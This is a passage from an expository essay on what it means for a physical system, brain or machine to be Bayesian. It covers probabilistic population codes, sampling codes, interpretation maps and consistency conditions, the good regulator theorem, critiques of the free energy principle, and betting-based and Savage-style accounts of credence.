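The robot could instead store $1/v$ and $m/v$, which statisticians call the natural parameters of the curve. It can then take in evidence by addition, as with the log-odds of the dealer's coin. The reading raises the first number from 0.25 to 1.25 and the second from 3.75 to 21.75, and dividing the second by the first again gives 17.4 for $m$. However, allowing for change becomes harder in this format. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) attributes the complexity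 of the Kalman filter's equations to the need to switch formats between predicting and taking in evidence.

Sometimes the robot doesn't need to store the variance either. The variance changes in the same way whatever the sensor reads, so if the robot repeats this routine, $K$ settles at about 0.62 within three rounds. An engineer could then build in 0.62 as a constant and have the robot store only the mean. The estimates would be almost identical, but the robot's uncertainty would be part of its design, and the robot could no longer adjust if the sensor got worse.

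### Adding spikes to multiply probabilities

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and the same stimulus produces a different pattern of spikes each time. Neuroscientists had usually treated this variability as a nuisance. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on it to represent uncertainty. As Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, explain, any given pattern could have come from several stimuli, so each pattern comes with a likelihood for every stimulus that might have caused it. In what Ma and colleagues called a probabilistic population code, the logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of the activity:

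$$\log p(s\mid\mathbf r)=\sum_i r_i\,h_i(s)+\text{const}$$

Here $s$ is the stimulus, $r_i$ is the number of spikes from neuron $i$ in a short period, and $h_i(s)$ is how strongly each spike counts in favour of $s$. The constant does not depend on $s$. In the simplest case, the prior is flat, the neurons fire independently and at random, and their average total output is the same for every stimulus. Then $h_i(s)$ is the logarithm of neuron $i$'s average response to $s$, which follows from the likelihood in *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*.

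Two neurons could encode the probability that a line tilts left rather than right. Say neuron A fires 4 spikes on average for a left tilt and 2 for a right tilt, and neuron B does the reverse. Each spike from A then doubles the odds of a left tilt, and each spike from B halves them. If A fires 5 times and B 3 times, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. If a similar pair of neurons for touch fires 4 and 3 times, its odds are 2 to 1. Adding the two responses gives 9 and 6 spikes and odds of 8 to 1, the same result as multiplying the two likelihoods. Stronger activity also means more confidence, because doubling the first response to 10 and 6 spikes raises its odds to 16 to 1.

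The counting agent's memory has the same mathematical form. With a flat prior, the logarithm of its posterior after $k$ heads and $m$ tails is

$$\log p(\theta\mid k,m)=k\log\theta+m\log(1-\theta)+\text{const},$$

so its two counts play the part of two neurons' spikes. If the formula alone were enough to make something a code for probabilities, the counting agent would have one.

It is less certain that real neurons fit the formula. According to Echeveste and Lengyel, experiments have confirmed that a linear function of neural activity can recover the likelihood of a stimulus, but those experiments varied at most one irrelevant feature, such as the contrast of an image. Theoretical work suggests that a linear function might not be enough if irrelevant features varied more realistically. The code also makes it harder to ignore an unwanted variable by averaging over it.

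### Credences as sampling propensities

In a sampling code, an internal model produces possible situations at random, and the system's credence in an outcome is the rate at which the model produces it. Icard illustrates this with a simple neural network called a Boltzmann machine. It has one node for each of the five objects in the room and one weight for each of the ten pairs. The weight between stove and sink is 1.1, because they tend to go together, while the weight between stove and chair is −1.1. The network repeatedly picks a node at random, adds up its weights to the nodes that are currently on, and switches it on with probability

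$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{total}}}.$$

One can query the network about a room with a window and a lamp by keeping those two nodes on and letting it run. While the stove and sink are off, the chair's total is 2.0, so the chair comes on with probability 0.88. The total is lower whenever the stove or sink is on, and in the long run the chair is on 81% of the time. No part of the network stores this 81%. The ten weights determine all 80 of Icard's conditional probabilities, and a network for forty objects would need only 780 weights.

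This network can capture only relations between pairs. Icard notes that chairs and sinks might rarely occur together in general but often do in rooms with a minibar. Capturing that would take a more complex model.

A weather simulator also produces outcomes at certain rates, but nobody thinks it has credences. So Icard sets three conditions for a state to count as subjective probability. It must capture how likely things look from the agent's viewpoint, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide action. Philosophers have often tried to meet these conditions through behaviour alone. Frank Ramsey, for instance, identified the strength of a belief with how far someone is prepared to act on it. Icard instead identifies strength of belief with the internal model's tendency to produce an outcome. This makes sense for processes like vision, where there are no bets to observe.

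An agent can use samples to choose an action by drawing a few, adding up how well each available action would turn out across them, and taking the one with the highest total. If the question is just whether a room with a window and a lamp has a chair, someone who draws one sample will say yes 81% of the time, while someone who goes with the majority of three will say yes 91% of the time.

The rule could explain why people who have learnt that one answer is right on 70% of trials often give it only about 70% of the time, although they would do better to give it every time. Icard reports that the number of samples needed to explain such choices rises with the stakes. A 2008 study by Vul and Pashler points to variation within individuals, which matters because the same pattern could arise across a group if each person followed a different fixed rule. Vul and Pashler asked people to estimate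 the same quantities twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the guesses themselves, especially when they were made three weeks apart, as expected if both were samples from one distribution.

Icard uses this account to answer three common worries about probabilities in the mind. Harman's worry about complexity is much weaker because a small model can determine a vast number of probabilities, and drawing one or two samples can take little computation. But drawing perfect samples is generally as hard as exact calculation, so a real mind would have to use biased ones.

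One objection is that credences are too imprecise to be exact probabilities, since it seems absurd to ask whether someone's credence that there is a chair is 0.81 or 0.81001. Icard replies that a physical tendency can have a definite strength even if the person who has it cannot feel that strength and an experimenter cannot measure it exactly.

The worry about coherence is that people's judgements often violate the laws of probability. On Icard's account, the underlying credences are the chances of a physical process, so they cannot violate these laws. The judgements violate them because people draw only a few samples or use the wrong model. We therefore cannot criticise people for having incoherent credences of this kind, only for using their internal models badly.

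However, someone can have credences in this sense without being fully Bayesian, because the account defines what a credence is but leaves open how credences change. In the network, switching on the sink node and keeping it on has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule. But a person who learns about a sink might change their model in some other way and would still have credences.

### Biased judgements from a coherent model

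In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged that more words end in "-ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "-ing" has "n" in that position. Icard suggests that people sample examples for each question separately, and "-ing" words come to mind more easily.

Separate sampling can produce such errors even when everything is equally easy to recall. In the room network, the probability of a stove is 0.30 and the probability of both a stove and a sink is 0.17. Someone who draws one sample for each question will answer yes to "a stove and a sink" and no to "a stove" about 12% of the time.

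Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, add a theory of how people turn samples into a number. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders whether they could knock a coconut off a stick with one throw. They remember or imagine $N$ throws, of which $S$ succeed. Their estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a prior that favours neither outcome. When $\beta=1$, this is the counting agent's formula applied to imagined throws. After a single imagined success, the raw frequency would make success certain, but the formula gives a more sensible 2/3.

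The prior makes estimates from small samples more accurate if it is roughly right, but it also makes them incoherent. If the one imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off, the estimate is 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks it off, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first. The prior also pulls estimates towards the middle. With eight samples and $\beta=1$, the average estimate of an event with probability $p$ is $0.8p+0.1$. Something 95% likely under the internal model would get an average estimate of 86%, which fits the common finding that people avoid extreme probabilities.

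A rival theory, the "probability theory plus noise" model, predicts the same average estimates for simple events without using a prior. In this model, people count examples but sometimes misread them, so someone who misreads one example in ten will also give an average estimate of $0.8p+0.1$. The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities and about how widely individual answers vary. In two new experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average judgements better. Either model could better predict the spread of answers, depending on how many samples the researchers assumed people draw. These results favour one account of what people do with samples, but people use samples in both theories, so the comparison cannot show that they do.

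Zhu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a brain working this way does not represent probabilities at all. Icard says that much the same kind of process represents them implicitly. They agree about the mechanism, so they disagree about what counts as representing a probability.

### When activity counts as a code

The main objection to the middle view is that it counts too many things as codes for probability. Haefner and colleagues point out that information about probabilities is already present in the retina, since anyone who knows how images arise can apply Bayes' rule to its output. A posterior can also be calculated from a complete list of coin tosses. If a memory counted as a belief whenever a posterior could be calculated from it, every record of the evidence would be a belief.

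Finding activity that rises and falls with uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. People are less sure of a line's tilt when the image is faint, so a neuron that responds only to contrast will appear to track their uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, whose authors include Block, propose four tests:

- Sensitivity: the activity changes when uncertainty changes.
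- Specificity: it still does so when other features, such as contrast, stay the same.
- Invariance: it does not change with features that make no difference to uncertainty.
- Functionality: it affects behaviour that ought to depend on uncertainty.

In a more demanding version of the last test, researchers keep the image fixed and check whether the uncertainty they decode from the brain still predicts what people do. Some studies have found that it does, but Walker and colleagues warn that attention or some other internal process could be responsible.

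Establishing which code a group of neurons uses is also hard, because the answer depends on what the probabilities are about. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) describes a model in which neurons produce samples of the features that make up an image. Their activity is a sampling code when read as information about those features, but it looks like a population code when read as information about the image's orientation. This flexibility makes the theories difficult to refute. For example, a sampling code for velocity predicts that neurons' activity will vary more when an object's velocity is ambiguous. Haefner and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis that found no such increase in a motion-sensitive area, but a defender of sampling can reply that the neurons there represent something other than velocity.

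Haefner and colleagues answer the retina problem with a requirement about use. Activity represents a probability distribution if there is a mapping from one to the other and later processing follows the laws of probability under that mapping. Icard's third condition similarly requires a credence to affect behavior. Someone who keeps picturing a snake reciting Shakespeare has a strong tendency to produce that image, but the image doesn't affect how they behave on the trail, so the tendency is not a credence. This requirement excludes beliefs that never make any difference, and some philosophers would object that a belief needs no connection with action.

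The counting agent uses its counts in the right way. After 3 heads and 1 tail its forecast of heads is 0.67, and after 7 heads and 3 tails it is also 0.67. Another tail lowers the first forecast to 0.57 but the second only to 0.62. The forecast should move less after ten tosses than after four because the posterior is narrower, and the agent achieves this without storing a separate measure of confidence. Its use of the counts also determines which prior they go with, since another prior would give different forecasts. The two counts therefore encode a posterior by Haefner and colleagues' definition, though the same numbers would not if nothing used them.

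Icard's conditions are harder for the counting agent to meet. If it only prints forecasts, it wants nothing and its counts guide no choices. A sceptic could also describe it as an averager with a shrinking step size. But suppose it also paid for extra tosses when it had seen only a few, and accepted or refused bets on whether the coin's bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A single posterior would explain all of this behaviour, whereas the averager's rule would explain only the forecasts.

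## The view that a consistent reading of the states is enough

On the third view, a system is Bayesian if an observer can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that, whenever the state changes, the belief changes according to Bayes' rule. The states need not look like probabilities, and the system need not use them for anything. The sceptic who calls the counting agent an averager and the admirer who calls it a Bayesian can therefore both be right.

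Virgo and colleagues worked out this view in the 2021 paper that describes the two coin-counting machines. They ask when a physical system is learning about its surroundings and when its surroundings merely affect it. Their answer always depends on an interpretation chosen by the observer, but whether that interpretation works is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

### The consistency condition

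In this theory, a machine is anything with internal states that change in response to inputs. When it receives input $s$ in state $y$, it moves to state $y'$ with probability $\gamma(y'\mid y,s)$. To read the machine as reasoning about something fixed, such as a coin's bias, an observer has to supply two more functions. The model $\phi(s\mid h)$ is the probability of input $s$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. The interpretation map $\psi(h\mid y)$ is the credence in $h$ that the observer attributes to the machine when it is in state $y$.

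For a finite number of states, inputs and hypotheses, the reading is consistent if every transition that can happen, meaning every one with $\gamma(y'\mid y,s)>0$, satisfies

$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')\quad\text{for every }h,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \psi_S(s\mid y)=\sum_{h}\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h).$$

The left side is the belief attributed to the old state, before the input, multiplied by the likelihood. On the right, $\psi_S(s\mid y)$ is the probability of the input under that belief, and $\psi(h\mid y')$ is the belief attributed to the new state. Dividing both sides by $\psi_S(s\mid y)$ gives Bayes' rule, with the old state supplying the prior and the new state the posterior.

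If the hidden thing can change, the observer replaces $\phi$ with $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$, the probability that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and produces the input $s$ as it does so. The condition then describes one round of filtering:

$$\sum_h\psi(h\mid y)\,\kappa(h',s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h'\mid y')$$

Statisticians already knew many examples of consistent readings as conjugate priors. A conjugate prior is a family of distributions in which updating any member by Bayes' rule gives another member, as with Beta distributions for coin tosses. Virgo and colleagues show that when a machine is deterministic and the hidden quantity is fixed, their condition for a consistent reading is exactly the definition of a conjugate prior, with the machine's state corresponding to the family's parameters. Statisticians usually start with a model and look for a convenient update rule, whereas here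 the observer starts with the update rule and looks for a model that would make sense of it.

### One memory with many readings

The simpler of the two coin machines stores only $d$, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose an observer reads it as knowing that the coin's bias is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal prior odds. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the interpretation map is

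$$\psi(0.7\mid d)=\frac{(7/3)^d}{1+(7/3)^d}.$$

At $d=2$ the odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. The machine can reach this state from $d=1$ when the coin lands heads. At $d=1$ the credence in 0.7 is 0.7, so the left-hand side of the condition is $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. The probability of heads is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, so the right-hand side is $0.58\times0.845$, which is also 0.49. The condition holds for every value of $d$ and either result of the toss.

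A second observer reads the same machine's states as beliefs about a coin whose bias is either 0.6 or 0.4. Each head then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so $d=2$ means odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.692. This reading is as consistent as the first, and so is the reading for any other pair of biases $p$ and $1-p$ and any prior odds. Measuring every transition the machine makes therefore wouldn't show whether $d=2$ means a probability of 0.845 or 0.692.

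The condition still rules out some readings. Suppose a third observer proposes biases of 0.8 and 0.5. A head multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a tail multiplies them by 0.4, so one of each multiplies them by 0.64. But the machine is then back in its original state, so that state would have to represent two different beliefs. A flat prior over every bias fails for the same reason, because a head and a tail together make a bias near one half more probable.

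The counting machine has even more readings. Virgo and colleagues point out that it has every reading the simpler machine has, because the two counts determine their difference. After three heads and one tail, an observer can consistently attribute to it either the curve Beta(4,2) or a credence of 0.845 that the bias is 0.7 rather than 0.3.

Forecasts would separate these readings. If the simpler machine also announced a probability of heads on the next toss, then at $d=2$ the first two readings would predict different numbers:

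$$0.845\times0.7+0.155\times0.3=0.638,\qquad 0.692\times0.6+0.308\times0.4=0.538$$

An announcement of 0.638 would rule out the second reading, since nobody who thinks the bias is at most 0.6 should forecast more than 0.6. An announcement of 0.538 would fit the second reading, but it would also fit the first if the prior odds on 0.7 were about 0.27 to 1. The forecast at $d=0$ would then distinguish the two, because it would be 0.50 under the second reading and 0.39 under the first with those prior odds.

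This test works only if the observer takes the announcement to be an honest forecast, which is an assumption about what the machine is for. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) build such assumptions into the theory. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent acts for reward without seeing the world's full state. On their definition, a system solves a POMDP if it has a consistent reading and its outputs are the best possible actions given the beliefs in that reading. They call the system and the POMDP together an agent. Outputs rule out readings only as far as they are informative. For example, a machine that announced only which side of the coin was likelier would fit both readings.

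### What the condition excludes and what it lets through

Every machine has at least one consistent reading. An observer can attribute to it a single hypothesis, held with certainty, and no input will ever require that belief to change. Such readings are trivial because the belief is the same in every state. To distinguish Bayesian systems from others, the third view has to require a non-trivial reading, and that requirement is very demanding.

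Suppose a counter runs from −5 to 5, and electrical noise can occasionally throw it from any state into any other, whatever the input. Take any state $y$ and any input $s$ to which the reading gives some probability. By the consistency condition, the next belief must be

$$\psi(h\mid y')=\frac{\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)}{\psi_S(s\mid y)}.$$

The new state $y'$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Since every state is a possible next state, they must all carry this one belief, and the reading is trivial. Virgo and colleagues prove this for every finite machine in which all transitions are possible, whatever their probabilities. A fault that makes every transition possible therefore leaves only trivial readings, whether it occurs half the time or once in a billion steps.

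Even a noiseless counter has a problem at its limits. If it stays at 5 when another head arrives, a head must leave the belief at 5 unchanged. With biases of 0.7 and 0.3, that is possible only if the belief is already certain. A tail then moves the counter to 4, and because no toss can change a certain belief, the belief at 4 must also be certain, as must the belief at every lower state. So the reading that works perfectly for an ideal machine with unlimited states is never exactly right for a real counter that sticks at its ends, and at best holds until the counter reaches a limit.

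Brains and computers are finite, and brains at least are noisy, so a useful version of this view needs to tolerate errors. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but they do not give any. Such a condition would have to specify how much error to allow, and one that allows more error will also admit more readings.

The condition is very lenient in another respect. If the reading gives an input a probability of zero, both sides of the equation are zero and the next belief can be anything. The 2021 paper gives the example of a machine with three states, which an observer reads as "undecided", "certain of the first hypothesis" and "certain of the second". The first input moves the machine to one of the two "certain" states. If a contrary input arrives later, the machine can jump to another state at random and the reading remains consistent. Virgo and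 colleagues compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. They also suggest stricter versions of the condition, such as one that leaves some states without a belief.

Consistent beliefs don't have to be true either. The condition concerns only the machine and its interpretation, so no fact about the outside world can violate it. If the heads-minus-tails machine receives 100 tosses of a fair coin, $d$ ends up about 8 away from zero on average. At $d=8$, the first reading gives a credence of 99.9% to a bias of 0.7, although the actual bias is 0.5, a value to which the reading assigns no credence at all. This seems right as an account of belief, since a person can also reason correctly from a false assumption. But it means that a consistent reading doesn't guarantee that the machine knows anything.

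### Thermostats, doorstops and clocks

Some systems do their jobs well without any obvious beliefs. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, but their theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for all good regulators by changing the definition, so that a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, such as that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees.

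A simple thermostat shows how the proof works. Suppose that a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater off if the room is at 21 degrees or more, turns it on at 19 or less, and leaves it alone at 20. Its job is to keep the room between 18 and 22. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the system goes round a loop of four combinations:

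$$(\text{on},19)\to(\text{on},20)\to(\text{off},21)\to(\text{off},20)\to(\text{on},19)$$

In general, let $x$ be the regulator's state and $y$ the state of its environment, and let $G$ be the set of combinations that count as success. The regulator is good if there is some non-empty set $R$ of combinations, all of them inside $G$, that the whole system never leaves once it is there. For the thermostat, $R$ can be the four combinations in the loop. The observer then attributes to each state of the regulator the belief that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with it:

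$$\psi(x)=\{\,y:(x,y)\in R\,\}$$

So when the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. If the heater is on, one step of heating turns the possibilities 19 and 20 into 20 and 21, and a sensor reading of 21 then leaves only 21. The heater goes off, and the belief attached to the off state, "20 or 21", includes the right answer but is less precise than the evidence allows. The theorem permits this kind of forgetting because a new belief must include every possibility that the old belief and the evidence leave open, but may include others.

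The general proof works the same way. If the environment's state is among those the regulator considers possible, the combination is in $R$. The system never leaves $R$, so the next combination is also in $R$, and the environment's next state is among those the regulator then considers possible. Because $R$ lies inside $G$, the regulator is succeeding in every possibility it considers. The converse also holds, so being a good regulator and having suitable beliefs about the environment are equivalent.

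The beliefs still depend on the observer's choice of $R$. If the heater is on at 18 degrees, the room warms to 19 and the system joins the loop, so an observer could add that combination to $R$. The thermostat would then believe, with the heater on, that the room was at 18, 19 or 20 degrees.

The theorem covers even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief is always the whole of $R$, which means only that the door is somewhere it ought to be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and advise against taking it too seriously. They contrast it with a detective who eliminates suspects until one remains, and whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. The two cases differ in how closely the agent's state and the world's state depend on each other, but Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of this dependence. Without one, the fact that a system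 regulates something well is no evidence that it contains anything like a posterior.

A related result connects these attributed beliefs to the internal model principle in control theory. Roughly, the principle holds that a controller can fully counteract a class of disturbances only if it contains a model of whatever produces them. In this tradition, a model is a simplified copy. Each state of the original corresponds to one state of the model, and the two change in step. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reverses this correspondence, so that each state of the model stands for the set of original states it could represent. The paper proves that these sets satisfy a version of the consistency condition for filtering, again with possibilities in place of probabilities.

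A twelve-hour clock is a model of the time of day in this sense. When it shows three, its belief is "3 a.m. or 3 p.m.", and an hour later its belief is "4 a.m. or 4 p.m.", which is what anyone with the first belief should conclude. Baltieri and colleagues show that all the beliefs they derive from the principle are like the clock's in two ways. They change without using any observations, and the sets of possibilities for different states never overlap. The thermostat's beliefs do overlap, because 20 degrees is possible under both. Most learning would be impossible under these restrictions, so interpretation maps are the more general idea.

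### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account of belief is the main philosophical inspiration for this work. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The alternative, the physical stance, means predicting its behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. Biehl and Virgo describe Dennett as recommending the intentional stance when it predicts better. Their own test is whether reading the system as having beliefs is consistent with its physical dynamics, which they assume are already known. The thermostat passes this test even though an engineer with a wiring diagram gains nothing by talking about its beliefs.

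McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, apply a similar idea to outward behaviour alone. They attribute to a system a belief about its environment and a goal, and the attribution is permissible if the system acts in the best way to reach that goal. They show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and usually has many. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They take no position on whether such a system is truly an agent.

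McGregor and colleagues show that, under this approach, the beliefs an observer attributes to an agent can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose a robot has two presses to find which of two buttons is correct. It gets no feedback, and the left button is correct with probability 0.6. The best plan is to press each button once. The robot learns nothing from pressing the left button, so ordinary updating leaves the probability at 0.6, and an agent with that belief and one press remaining would press the same button again. To explain the robot's switch to the right-hand button, an observer has to attribute to it the belief that the first press failed. They call this value-laden filtering. The attributed belief changes by Bayes' rule, but as if the agent knew it had not yet succeeded, because its next action matters only in that case.

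Many philosophers will doubt that beliefs of this kind are beliefs, because a person's opinion about a coin does not seem to depend on who is observing them. Defenders can reply that the observer's freedom is limited. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that the patterns that make a reading possible are real properties of the system, and the reading with biases of 0.8 and 0.5 does not fit the heads-minus-tails machine, whatever an observer prefers. The same physical facts can also have several good descriptions, as when one thermometer shows both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

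Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures can be converted into each other and never conflict about the weather, but the two coin readings lead to different decisions. If a ticket costs 60 pence and pays a pound if the next toss lands heads, someone with a credence of 0.845 in one pair of biases should buy it, and someone with a credence of 0.692 in another pair should refuse. If the machine never buys or refuses anything, it is hard to see what could make one of the beliefs its own. A defender of the third view can accept this and say that there is no further fact about which belief the machine has. For anyone who thinks that a belief must have a definite content, a consistent reading is at most a necessary condition.

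Whatever else is needed probably lies outside the states themselves. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the wider context favours one reading, for example if a designer intended it or evolution selected for it. According to the later paper on regulators, biology might also single out some goals as more basic than others, such as an organism's continued existence. Rescorla's requirement that credences explain something would narrow the choice further by excluding the doorstop, and probably the thermostat, whose simple rule already explains everything it does.

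### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle would remove the observer's choice by deriving the beliefs from physics. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, apply it to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings while settling into a stable long-run pattern of activity. They hold that we can construe any such thing as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference, because its internal states parametrise beliefs about its surroundings.

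The theory divides the world into external states $\eta$, internal states $\mu$ and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The boundary consists of sensory states $s$, such as the surface of a bacterium, and active states $a$, such as the filaments with which it moves. Given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. Let $p$ be the long-run probability of each combination of states, and let $q(\eta\mid\mu)$ be the belief that the internal state encodes. The free energy is

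$$F=-\ln p(s,a,\mu)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\eta\mid\mu)\,\big\|\,p(\eta\mid s,a,\mu)\,\big].$$

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoded belief is from the true posterior, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Friston argued in 2013 that the system's average motion can be described equally well as following the slope of the first term or the slope of $F$. If both descriptions are right, the slope of the divergence must be zero. Friston concluded that the divergence itself must be at its minimum of zero, and that the internal states therefore encode the correct posterior.

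Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found errors in several steps. Published versions of the theory defined the Markov blanket in two ways, by which states influence which and by statistical independence, and neither definition implies the other. Even for systems that satisfy both, the paper gives counterexamples in which no belief encoded by the internal states alone makes the two descriptions of the motion agree.

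They also showed that a divergence with no slope need not be zero. Suppose a system's belief about the position of some food is a bell curve with the correct standard deviation of 1 metre, but always centred 3 metres too far east. The divergence is then $3^2/2=4.5$ in every state, so it has no slope, and the system passes Friston's test even though it is always wrong about where the food is. Biehl and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how large the divergence can be.

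In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted some of these points but denied that any of them undermines the principle. They said the principle applies only when both definitions of the boundary hold and certain circular flows between the inside and the outside are absent, conditions that early versions had not made explicit. They also agreed that the divergence can be large, but argued that its size doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, because the motion is then the same. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees it is constant.

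On their account, we can read the system as performing exact inference, but then nobody can specify the form of its beliefs. Or an observer can choose a form, such as a bell curve, and the system will look as if it roughly performs approximate inference. This brings back the problem of the heads-minus-tails machine, because the motion alone does not determine what the system believes. If a belief centred on the food and one centred 3 metres away fit the motion equally well, we need something other than the motion to choose between them.

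In their reply, Friston and colleagues also made clear that the beliefs belong to average internal states. For each state of the boundary, the average of the internal states that accompany it encodes the belief. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. But if an internal state is −1 half the time and +1 the other half, its average is 0, a state the system is never in. In the 2021 version of their critique, Biehl and colleagues raise a similar worry about formulations that use the most likely internal state. That state depends only on the boundary, so it is unclear why the inside of the system, and not the boundary itself, should count as encoding the belief. They regard these formulations as a different theory, to which their counterexamples do not apply.

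Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley then published a second critique, focused on simple linear systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discussed an ambiguity that the critics had identified in the equations, but argued that the critics had misinterpreted the slopes and minima of free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, found the critics' derivations largely correct on two points, granted that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about whole paths through time would avoid the problem. Lancelot Da Costa, a co-author of the 2020 reply, recalls in the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) that the principle began as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, which Da Costa set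 out to provide there.

Even a fully rigorous version of the free energy principle would treat error differently from the theory of interpretation maps. The principle takes the system's model of the world from the world's actual long-run behaviour, so the model cannot be false. Under an interpretation map, a machine can reason consistently from a false model, as the heads-minus-tails machine does with a fair coin. Virgo and colleagues found the ingredients of an interpretation map in the free energy literature but could not tell whether those ingredients satisfy any consistency condition.

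## The view that Bayesian behaviour is enough

On the fourth view, an agent is as-if Bayesian if its forecasts, bets and choices are those of a Bayesian, whatever it stores. This covers the curve agent, the counting agent and the averager with a shrinking step size. It also covers a device that does no arithmetic and looks up each forecast in a table with one entry for every possible sequence of tosses. For sequences of up to ten tosses, the table needs 2,047 entries.

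Someone who takes this view can accept that credences are real. Many of its supporters think a credence is a pattern in what an agent would choose, so an agent can have one without storing a number.

### Credences as betting prices

Bruno de Finetti turned this idea into a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, your credence in an event is $p$ if you would buy or sell, for $p$ units of value, a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. If the counting agent cares equally about every penny, after three heads and one tail it will trade 67p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, so its credence in heads is 0.67.

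An observer can also use prices to tell how unsure the agent is about the coin's bias. Someone certain that the bias is exactly 2/3 would pay 44p for a ticket on two heads in a row. The counting agent would pay 48p, because a first head would raise its forecast for the second from 4/6 to 5/7. From the prices of tickets on longer and longer runs, the observer could reconstruct the agent's whole posterior as closely as they liked without examining its internals.

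An agent whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money. If it pays 67p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 40p for one worth £1 on tails, it spends £1.07 and gets back exactly £1. Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed measuring belief by action, noted that any such violation lets a clever opponent arrange a set of bets that loses the agent money however things turn out. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose prices obey the laws.

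Betting prices are an imperfect measure of belief, though. People may bet insincerely, and a large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep someone awake. The prize may also lose its value if the event occurs. The encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who, during the 1999 solar eclipse, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. And since a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, a price in pounds reflects both how likely someone thinks an event is and how much they want the money.

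### From preferences to probabilities

Ramsey solved this by working out values and credences together from preferences alone. He first finds a proposition $N$ that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the agent prefers a sunny day at the beach to a wet one. If it is indifferent between "sunny if $N$, wet if not" and "wet if $N$, sunny if not", its credence in $N$ is 1/2. Gambles on $N$ then provide a scale of value, because an outcome as good as an even gamble between two others must lie halfway between them in value.

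With that scale, an observer can measure any other credence. If the agent is indifferent between getting $A$ for certain and a gamble that gives $B$ if $X$ is true and $C$ otherwise, then

$$P(X)=\frac{u(A)-u(C)}{u(B)-u(C)},$$

where $u$ is the value, or utility, of an outcome. If a sunny beach is worth 10, a wet one 0 and the cinema 7, an agent that is indifferent between the cinema and the beach has a credence of 0.7 that it will be sunny.

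Leonard Savage developed this into a full representation theorem in 1954. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences over all such acts. The main assumptions are these:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act it prefers.
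- If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so in every state that it doesn't treat as impossible.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- It can divide the possibilities so finely that changing an outcome in one small part never reverses a strict preference.

With a technical condition or two, these assumptions imply that there is exactly one probability function $p$, and a utility function $u$ that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

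$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))>\sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

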